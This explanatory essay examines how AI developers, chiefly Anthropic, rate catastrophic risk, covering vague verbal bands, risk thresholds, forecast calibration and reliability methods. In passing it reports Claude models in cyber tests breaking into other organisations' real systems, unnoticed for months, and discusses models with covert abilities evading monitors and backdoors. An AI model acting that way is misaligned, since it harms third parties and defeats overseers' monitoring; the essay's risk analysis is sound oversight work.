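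Without numbers, a rating can also stay the same while the risk rises. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from the company's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible". The February rating for sabotage was worded almost identically. Anthropic later assessed a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found the risk very low but higher than for previous models. The "very low" band is evidently wide enough to include a noticeable increase, and nobody outside the company knows its upper limit.

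### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gave the next full set of ratings. It covered the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased system known as Model 2. Anthropic had renamed the sabotage category "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and raised its rating to "low".

The two ratings cover slightly different events. In February, Anthropic's account of sabotage included innocent mistakes by a model in a high-stakes situation. In August, as Mowshowitz notes, it excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code. That left misalignment, which Anthropic defines roughly as processing inside a model that could affect its behaviour and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The rating went up even though the category had become narrower in this respect.

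Anthropic's argument in August resembles the calculation for the house and its flood barrier. It classifies misalignment by whether staff know about it or have missed it, and by whether it shows up almost everywhere or only in particular situations. The risk from each kind is the probability that it occurs, multiplied by the harm expected if it does and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

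Almost all of the inputs to these ratings are words rather than numbers. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed, and "somewhat likely" that it would prevent a catastrophe if a model did. Reading these phrases as 1% and 70% gives a 0.3% chance that such misalignment exists and causes a catastrophe, while reading them as 5% and 50% gives 2.5%, about eight times as much.

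The parts of the argument also depend on one another. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, which would let them secretly plan or act in ways that defeat monitoring. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A model that could hide its aims would be more likely both to pass the tests for misalignment and to get past the monitors later. This would be a common-cause failure, so multiplying the probabilities that the tests and the monitors fail, as if they were independent, would understate the risk.

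Anthropic attributed the change in rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents during tests of Claude models' hacking ability. Staff or contractors told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the open internet. In three cases, they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic disclosed these cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found more transcripts that the search had missed, including a fourth case from January.

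None of these break-ins was a catastrophe, and the models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions. The break-ins matter to the rating mainly because they went unnoticed for so long. Anthropic argues in part that a misaligned model would probably have to try several times to do serious harm, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. Mowshowitz replies that the company found these incidents only through a retrospective review, begun after similar trouble at OpenAI.

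Raising a risk rating can be consistent with standing by the argument for the old one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% if the argument is sound and 2% if it has a serious flaw. If Anthropic thinks there is a 2% chance of such a flaw, the overall risk is about 0.05%. If the incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 10%, the overall risk rises to about 0.21%, about four times as high, even though the argument is unchanged. With Anthropic's real numbers, readers could have seen how much the incidents had reduced its confidence in the argument.

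Mowshowitz thinks the August argument never supported "very low". One of its claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor that someone trains into a model, is "low". The overall risk includes this one, so it must be at least "low" if the word means the same thing in both places. Mowshowitz would call the overall risk "medium". Since none of these bands has a defined boundary, Anthropic and Mowshowitz could agree on the probability and still disagree on the rating, or the other way round.

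In the same report, Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that millions of contractors' conversations had run without its biological-weapons filters. METR, a research group that tests AI models, has reviewed some of the ratings. METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August rating for misalignment using only the internal version of the report.

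### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold would fill this gap by setting a limit on acceptable risk. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Markus Anderljung give the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a model to do a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. They regard such limits as more principled than capability thresholds because the limits are defined directly in terms of harm, which is what people care about. But they think risk estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They add that regulators are ultimately better placed than companies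 to decide how much risk is acceptable.

To illustrate the first two steps with invented figures, suppose a board decides that a model may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. Its experts think that about 200 people a year have the intention and some basic training, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. The total chance without AI is therefore 0.02% a year. The board's limit allows this to rise to 0.12%, so the model may make each person up to six times as likely to succeed. Researchers can look for evidence of such an increase in a trial by giving volunteers harmless tasks that resemble parts of the process and comparing those who have the model with those who don't.

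The company would then publish a rule about a sixfold improvement. If there are in fact 2,000 such people, a model that only just satisfies the rule adds one percentage point a year, ten times the risk the board accepted, with the same test result. A company that starts with the capability threshold also accepts some level of risk, but the public doesn't know what that level is, and its own board may not either.

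In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, argued that the companies' existing frameworks imply an unreasonable degree of confidence. A company that keeps training until a test reveals a dangerous ability is relying on the test to reveal it in time and on the planned safeguards to be good enough. A threshold based only on ability does not show how likely this approach is to fail. If a company had to state that it accepted, say, a 1% chance of killing millions of people, its board and the public could at least argue about whether that was tolerable.

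The companies reply that nobody can estimate the odds of a catastrophe well enough. Anthropic wrote in August that the probabilities for automated research were hard to assess and that its staff had not agreed on an estimate. It said only that very large impacts were at least plausible once AI could do nearly all research. A false number could also do harm if a board treated it as a measurement.

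This is a good reason not to base the decision on a single number, but a weaker reason to publish no numbers at all. Anthropic's staff judged that their arguments supported "very low" and that the incidents justified "low". They could hardly have done so without at least a vague idea of where one ends and the other begins. They could publish that idea as a range, such as 0.01% to 1% a year, along with their disagreements. Publishing a wide range would be no less honest than publishing an adjective, and outsiders could compare the range with a stated tolerance.

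The companies' reply also assumes that capabilities are much easier to measure than risks. That was more clearly true when models failed most of the tests. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold had become difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

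Anthropic had a newer test, based on problems its own researchers had already solved. Model 2 found the root cause of 62.8% of them, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5, and the company thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. On the other part of the threshold, it believed AI had sped up progress but not yet doubled it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

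Companies can also move a threshold as a model approaches it. Anthropic changed its definition of the research threshold in April and July 2026 and its definition of the new-weapons threshold in May. It described the April change as mostly a clarification, and said when making the July change that the threshold had proved hard to put into practice. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to redefine a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous without technically crossing it. Both responses may be sensible, but they make the threshold less of a commitment. A risk threshold would offer some protection because the company would have to show that the new definition still kept the risk below the same limit.

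### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the published frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The assessors scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, which covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54%.

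Quantified risk tolerance was among the weakest areas. Almost none of the companies had stated how likely a given amount of harm would have to be before they considered it unacceptable. Many commitments were so vague that the assessors could not predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had complied.

The scores measure documents, so a company could have scored well and ignored its framework, or scored badly and been careful in practice. They also depend on how the assessors chose and weighted the criteria. The assessors suggest that low scores may be natural because the field is much younger than aviation. But a company can state a risk tolerance without the decades of accident data it would need to show that it is within that tolerance. Anthropic ranked first before it rewrote its policy in 2026. The rewrite added the Risk Reports and removed the unconditional promise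 to pause, so the current policy might score higher or lower.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Even a company that sets a numerical limit must choose a baseline against which to measure risk. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist anyway. In its February report, Anthropic distinguished this from absolute risk, which it defined as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices.

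Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophic attack would be 0.1% without advanced AI. Models from other companies have raised it to 1%, and a new model would raise it to 1.1%. The new model adds 0.1 percentage points compared with a world that has the other models, but it might add 0.9 points in a world without them, since criminals can already get much of the help it gives elsewhere. A company with a limit of 0.5 points would accept the model on the first comparison and reject it on the second, although the model and its safeguards are the same in both.

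The marginal comparison is the right one for predicting what happens if one company withholds one model, but it works badly as a rule for all companies. Like the ten small pathways in the previous section, ten successive releases that each add 0.1 points would all pass, but together they would add one point, twice the limit. Once one company releases a dangerous capability, the next can also more easily argue that its own version changes little.

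OpenAI's 2025 framework used the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for measuring a model's help with biological weapons. For new weapons, Anthropic's policy suggests a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date prevents the baseline from rising with each release, but as the date recedes, the comparison becomes a poorer measure of what withholding one more model would achieve. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

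Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to analyse absolute risk for every threat and to acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if the company's own contribution, the marginal risk, is small. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a report and then inform the board. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it explicitly. The company must also explain how its safeguards compare with those of competitors and what it has done to press for regulation.

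The choice of baseline also affects whether a model crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic counts the pace of AI progress as doubled only if it is twice the pace expected without significant help from AI and also twice the fastest sustained pace seen before such help. In July 2026 it considered a case in which human-led research was slowing and AI was making up the difference. If progress without AI would have fallen to half its old speed and AI kept it at the old speed, the pace would have doubled by the first measure but not changed by the second. Anthropic decided that such a case would not cross the threshold because progress could well continue at a steady rate instead of accelerating. An assessor using only the first measure would have concluded from the same evidence that the model had crossed it.

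## What it takes to show that a probability band is calibrated

Even if Anthropic replaced "very low" with a range such as 0.01% to 0.1% a year, its board would not know whether the range was right. Forecasters' standard method of checking probabilities against what happened works well for rain but badly for catastrophes.

### How forecasts are scored

A forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 200 days and a 70% chance on 100 others. Checking calibration means grouping the forecasts by stated probability and counting the wet days in each group. If the forecaster is well calibrated, there should be about 20 wet days in the first group and 70 in the second. Because of luck, anything from about 12 to 28 wet days in the first group would be unsurprising. If it rained on 40 of those 200 days, the chance of rain when the forecaster said 10% was evidently closer to 20%.

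The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Zero is a perfect score, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

A forecaster can be calibrated and still be useless. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One gives a 50% chance of rain every day, while the other says either 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are calibrated, but only the second can tell wet days from dry ones, an ability known as discrimination or refinement. The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination, so the first forecaster gets 0.25 and the second gets 0, the best possible score.

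If one in a thousand of the risks in a company's risk matrix occurs each year, an assessor who writes "0.1%" beside every entry will be calibrated, but the matrix will not show which risks are more likely. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that on low-probability questions, quoting the base rate (how often such events happen overall) can produce better calibration than a real attempt at forecasting. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats overall calibration as a minimal "sanity check". The check can discredit a set of forecasts, but passing it is weak evidence that they are good.

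### Why a clean record proves little

An assessor makes 100 independent forecasts, each giving an event a 0.1% chance, and none of the events happens. This table compares how likely that is if the forecasts are right and if the true chance is ten times lower:

| True chance of each event | No event in 100 | At least one event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 1.0% |

The clean record favours the lower rate by only 1.09 to 1. A board member who had thought the two rates equally plausible should now give the lower one a probability of 52%. The record would need about 3,300 forecasts without an event to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1. A single event in the first 100 would favour the higher rate by nearly 10 to 1, but a company cannot wait for a catastrophe to check its estimates.

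The difference barely changes the Brier score either. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. Stating 0.01% when the true chance is 0.1% adds 0.0009², or 0.00000081, while stating 60% when it is 50% adds 0.01, about 12,000 times as much.

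Choosing forecasters by their overall Brier score, where lower is better, can reward the wrong people. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a test with 50 questions on which the base rate is 50% and 50 on which it is 5%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the other questions, and scores 0.125. Another knows nothing about the rare events but improves the score on the even-chance questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and scores about 0.1 overall. A company that wanted someone to assess catastrophes would need the first forecaster, but would choose the second if it hired by Brier score.

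Scorers can instead use a logarithmic score, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, saying 60% when the true probability is 50% adds only about 15 times as much to the expected penalty as saying 0.01% when the true probability is 0.1%. But as long as the event doesn't happen, whoever stated the lowest probability still gets the best score.

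*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proposes separate tests for extreme outcomes, which can show whether a forecaster gives them too much or too little probability. These tests suit a long series of rainfall measurements, which includes some extreme storms, but they cannot be applied to a record with no catastrophes.

### The rule of three

A company with a clean record can at least ask how high the risk could plausibly be. If each of n independent trials has a chance p of failure, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

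(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true chance were higher than 3/n, a record with no events would occur less than one time in 20.

To lower the bound to 0.1% a year, n has to be about 3,000. If a trial is one frontier AI developer operating for one year, ten developers would need 300 years without a catastrophe. Five years without one would give a bound of about 6% a year, 60 times the target. The true risk could be far below that bound, but the record wouldn't be enough to establish that.

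Using smaller units does not help. A billion conversations without a catastrophe give an upper bound of three in a billion on the probability of a catastrophe in each conversation. For a company that handles a billion conversations a year, that bound still allows an average of three catastrophes a year.

The calculation also assumes that the years are comparable, but models change too fast for that. By its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had stronger models to assess than in February. A year in which no model could help much with a pathogen is poor evidence about a year in which one can. The safeguards, the users and what criminals know about getting past the filters also change. Ten companies in the same year are not ten independent trials either, because a flaw in a training method they all use could affect them all.

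### What engineers found when they tested critical software

Engineers reached the same limit with the software that flies aircraft and shuts down reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a program allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a program fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and the paper notes that cost rarely allows more than ten.

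They also checked whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. Using failure data from six programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that needed fixing would alone take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) starts from what an observer believes before testing. An observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate, and who sees it run for t hours without failing, should expect an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. To expect an even chance of a billion hours without failure, that observer must therefore already have seen the program run for a billion hours without failing. A shorter test is enough only for someone who had good reason to trust the program beforehand, and most of their confidence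 then comes from that reason rather than from the test.

Littlewood and Strigini applied similar reasoning to a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. With no other information, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a developer that had released ten models without a catastrophe would have a one-in-twelve chance of causing one with the eleventh. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but the ten releases alone can't justify a lower figure.

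Even this formula assumes that each release repeats the same experiment. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two products are, and so cannot tell how far an old product's record applies to a new one. A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and ruling that out would take another long run without failure.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely have to act and can be tested quickly, because testers can cover years of use in a short time. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all of them.

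Some AI safeguards resemble this exception. A developer could run a filter on three million harmful requests and, if it caught them all, put an upper bound of one in a million on its miss rate. However, Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be representative of real use, and attackers look for requests that the testers did not think of. The bound would also apply only to the filter, and someone who stole the model could run it without one.

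Some regulators responded by restricting what engineers could claim. British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed a lower failure rate, its designers had to add separate safety systems. The guidelines for civil aircraft software set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could show that a program met one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

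A frontier AI developer could adopt a version of the British rule and forbid its assessors to rate any catastrophe as less likely than, say, 0.1% a year. This would stop the company from claiming safety it could not demonstrate. But it would lump very different risks together at the bottom of the matrix, and a board whose limit was 0.01% a year could never approve anything.

### The lowest bands on verbal scales

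Intelligence analysts and climate scientists also have to judge events without long records, and they use standard words for ranges of probability. *Analytic Standards* (2015), Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets the terms for American intelligence agencies. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes the British equivalent, the PHIA yardstick, named after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a third scale for scientists working with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

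| Scale | Lowest term | Meaning | Next term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 | almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | very unlikely | 5–20% |
| PHIA | remote chance | above 0% to about 5% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| IPCC | exceptionally unlikely | below 1% | very unlikely | below 10% |

A board could not tell from any of these terms whether a risk was within a limit of 0.1% a year. The American scale has no term for a chance below 1%. The IPCC's lowest term covers both 0.9% and one in a million. British officials have had to plan for risks much smaller than 5%. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) required hazards in the national risk assessment to have at least a one-in-20,000 chance of happening within five years. The PHIA yardstick uses "remote chance" both for a hazard with that probability and for one a thousand times as likely.

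The British practice of rating confidence separately from likelihood is worth copying. Analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of their information, the rigour of their analysis and how fast the situation is changing. A developer could report "0.01% to 1% a year, low confidence", so that the board would not mistake a guess for a measurement. ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, and bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence.

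The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data, and numbers can make them look too precise. But readers may not understand the words as the analysts intended.

### How readers understand the words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probability that the scientists had in mind. One group saw only the words, and a second could also look up the IPCC's definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range in each sentence, which was the IPCC's own for one group and narrower for the other.

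The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as a probability of less than 10%. Among volunteers who read sentences without numbers, including those who could look up the definitions, the median estimate was 33%. When the sentences included numbers, the median was 17%, still above the IPCC's limit. Across the four main terms, adding numbers reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%.

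*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study that found the same pattern in almost 11,000 responses across 17 languages. In all 25 samples, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Putting numbers beside the words raised the share of correct readings from about 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely".

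Numbers help, but most readers still got the extreme terms wrong. Budescu told SciDev.Net (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that some participants may have been unable to set aside their own opinions about the climate. A board director who already thinks a catastrophe is impossible may likewise read "0.1% to 1%" as zero.

Budescu also recommends redefining terms such as "very unlikely" with wider ranges that match ordinary usage. In samples from Australia and the UK, such definitions raised the rate of correct readings from 26% to about 40%. Wider ranges may suit climate reports, but they would make the lowest bands even less useful for catastrophes.

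A developer could instead drop the words and give only numerical ranges. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people on a scale used by NATO. Participants understood numerical ranges, with or without words, better than words alone. However, these experiments tested much higher probabilities than those of catastrophes. In the 2009 study, volunteers answered on a slider 11.5 centimetres long, on which 0.1% and 0.01% would have been a tenth of a millimetre apart.

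### Do good forecasters stay calibrated on rare events?

If a company relies on its assessors' record on more common events instead of a record of catastrophes, it needs evidence that people who are calibrated at 20% and 70% are also calibrated at 0.1%. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has trained its own staff in forecasting, regards calibration as a skill that people can learn quickly and apply in many fields. The Early Warning Project, which forecasts mass atrocities, cites a four-year experiment in geopolitical forecasting as evidence that asking experts for numbers adds useful information. These are good reasons to train assessors and ask them for numbers, but they don't show that calibration carries over to such small probabilities.

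An ordinary forecasting record cannot show that a 1% probability band is calibrated, because someone who answers 500 questions may give a 1% chance on only 50 of them. Probably none of those 50 events will happen, whether the true chance of each is 1% or 0.1%, so the forecaster's reputation depends almost entirely on the other 450 questions.

There is also some evidence that judgement gets worse near zero. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how likely rare events are and to avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, recalls that asking the public for odds instead of percentages changed their estimates by a surprising amount. People with a stable belief would give equivalent answers in either format. The employee expects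 the effect to be smaller among experts and practised forecasters, which is plausible but would need testing.

General forecasting skill may not carry over to AI either. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave an average probability of 9.7% to a set of AI advances that then happened, while specialists in the field gave 24.6%. This evidence is suggestive, but it isn't a proper test of calibration because it leaves out the advances that did not happen. If forecasts are calibrated, about one in ten events given a 9.7% chance should occur.

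A commenter on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests giving more weight to forecasters who handle small probabilities well. A company could identify them by asking about events that are individually rare but common in total, such as accidents and illnesses in insurance records. With tens of thousands of cases, as with the insurer's 10,000 houses, an estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten would be easy to detect.

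The people who passed would probably do so by using accident statistics well. People can also get a very small probability right when they can calculate it, as with a lottery ticket. An assessor of AI catastrophes has no such statistics and can't calculate the probability directly, so they have to build an estimate from the parts of the problem that someone can measure or judge.

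## How to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened

Assessors have no past frequency from which to calculate the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened, so they use indirect evidence. They may study the failures that would have to combine to cause it, near misses, a model's capabilities in tests, or expert opinion. Each method produces an estimate that is partly measured and partly guessed, and which part is guessed depends on the method.

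### Breaking the event into parts

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of a rare accident from the chances of the more common failures that would cause it. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), the method became prominent during the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants. It uses event trees, which follow what could happen after an initial fault, and fault trees, which work back from an accident to its causes.

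Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years. It has two emergency generators. Each fails to start if its starter motor is broken (1%) or its fuel supply is blocked (1%), which is an "or" gate in the fault tree. The chance that a given generator fails is therefore 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%. Both generators have to fail before the plant is in danger (an "and" gate), and the chance of that is 2% × 2%, or one in 2,500. If the operators then fail to restore power in time one time in ten, the yearly chance of core damage by this route is 1/20 × 1/2,500 × 1/10, or one in 500,000. Engineers repeat the calculation for the other routes and add up the results.

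Engineers do not need to observe a meltdown to estimate how often a nuclear plant's emergency generators fail to start. Plants test the generators regularly, and engineers can pool the results from many plants, so an estimate such as 2% may be based on thousands of attempts.

Analysts can then compare the totals with a target. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 years of reactor operation. In aviation, the limit for catastrophic failures is less than one in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. The elevenfold difference between the nuclear and aviation targets does not measure their relative strictness, because a damaged core may kill nobody, while the aviation limit concerns failures that prevent a safe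 landing, and a reactor-year is a different unit of exposure from an aircraft-year.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, long enough for a rough check on estimates of meltdown risk. Five large reactors have melted down in that time: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American benchmark of one per 10,000. The reactors varied too much in design and regulation for this rate to refute any particular plant's assessment. The same tsunami also caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so they were not independent events.

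### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that burned through the cables of several safety systems. Multiplying those systems' separate failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing them together.

Suppose an AI developer has three safeguards against dangerous requests: the model's training to refuse, a filter on its answers, and a monitor that suspends suspicious accounts. Each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Now add a 2% chance of something that defeats all of them at once, such as a disguise for requests that works on every safeguard. The total becomes

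0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the first estimate. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Halving the individual failure rates to 5% would lower the total only to 2.0%, whereas halving the chance of the shared cause would lower it to 1.1%. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help.

Reactor analysts often use a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with other components, and estimate it from incident records. AI developers have few such records, but they can test for some shared causes directly. If they run 10,000 attacks against all three safeguards together and 200 get through, the combined failure rate for those attacks is 2%, regardless of the results from testing each safeguard separately. This test will not reveal a shared weakness that none of the attacks exploits.

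### From reactors to AI models

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment for AI. Assessors examine a model's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and systems, and the parts of society it could harm. For each, they write scenarios that lead step by step from the model to the harm. They then estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened. In a simple case, they multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm.

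The result goes into one of nine likelihood levels, most of them covering a factor of ten, and one of six severity levels. The period is fixed at the start, for example at one year or five. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. Part of it looks like this:

| Chance in the period | 700+ deaths | 40,000+ deaths | 3.5 million+ deaths | 500 million+ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
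| Above 1 in 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

This matrix gives rare disasters a higher priority than Cox's colouring does, which gives the lowest priority to everything in the bottom row. A one-in-10-million chance of 500 million deaths and a one-in-1,000 chance of 40,000 deaths both get a 6, which is reasonable because the expected deaths are 50 and 40. However, the likelihood scale has no level for one in a billion, because the second-lowest level ends at one in 100 million and the lowest begins at one in a trillion.

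Estimating the probabilities is harder. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network cannot be divided into parts with known failure rates, as a power grid can. A model may also fail in a way that nobody included in the tree. And some of the worst harms would come from a system that works very well at something nobody wanted, a kind of failure with no equivalent in the maintenance records of a pump.

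Assessors have to estimate the probabilities of many steps by judgement. If they estimate the probabilities of a scenario's three steps at 20%, 10% and 1%, these multiply to a 0.02% chance of the whole scenario. If each estimate is a third of the true value, the true chance is 0.54%, which is 27 times higher and in the next likelihood level up. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but assessors who underestimate a model's abilities at one step are likely to do so at the others.

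When assessors still disagree after discussion, the framework's rule is to use the highest well-justified estimate, to avoid understating the risk. This is sensible for a warning system, but it produces a cautious upper estimate that should not be expected to match how often the event occurs. The summary then reports the highest risk level among the scenarios without adding their probabilities, so it can still understate the risk of a disaster that could happen in many individually unlikely ways.

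The framework is most useful as a record, because assessors must write down each step, the evidence for it, and how much the answer would change if an assumption were wrong. A critic can then dispute a 10% estimate for a step in the middle of the chain, which is easier than disputing a final rating of "low".

### Accidents that stopped short

A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied near misses at reactors since 1979. Its analysts take an incident, enter the equipment that failed into the plant's event tree, and calculate the chance of core damage given those failures. They call the incident a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million.

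The same reasoning gives a yearly risk, which is the number of incidents a year multiplied by the chance that each would have become a catastrophe. If an AI developer finds four cases in a year in which a model broke into an outside system, and judges that each had a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the estimated risk is 0.4% a year.

Only the first of these numbers is a count. If the incidents are independent, four in a year are consistent with a true average of between about 1 and 10 a year. The one in 1,000 is far less certain. An assessor who thought it was one in 100,000 would get 0.004% from the same incidents. Reactor analysts calculate this number from a model of the plant, but a developer has no comparable model of how a break-in might turn into a disaster.

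The count can be wrong too, because it includes only the incidents somebody noticed. Anthropic's first search of its test transcripts missed one of the four break-ins it eventually found. A second, independent search can help estimate how many remain. If one search finds 20 incidents and another finds 15, 10 of which the first also found, then the first search probably caught about two-thirds of the total, which would be around 30. This method fails if both searches overlook the same kind of incident, as they might if a model hid what it was doing.

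Assessors can also extrapolate from small losses to large ones. If cyberattacks costing over $1m happen 100 times a year and those costing over $10m happen ten times a year, each tenfold rise in cost makes an attack ten times rarer. On that trend, an attack costing over $10bn would happen once in 100 years. But if only five attacks a year cost over $10m, each tenfold rise would make them 20 times rarer, and the estimate would be once in 1,600 years. Halving one count therefore makes the estimated frequency 16 times lower. The trend may also change for losses larger than any yet observed, for instance because no ordinary criminal attack can shut down a national power grid.

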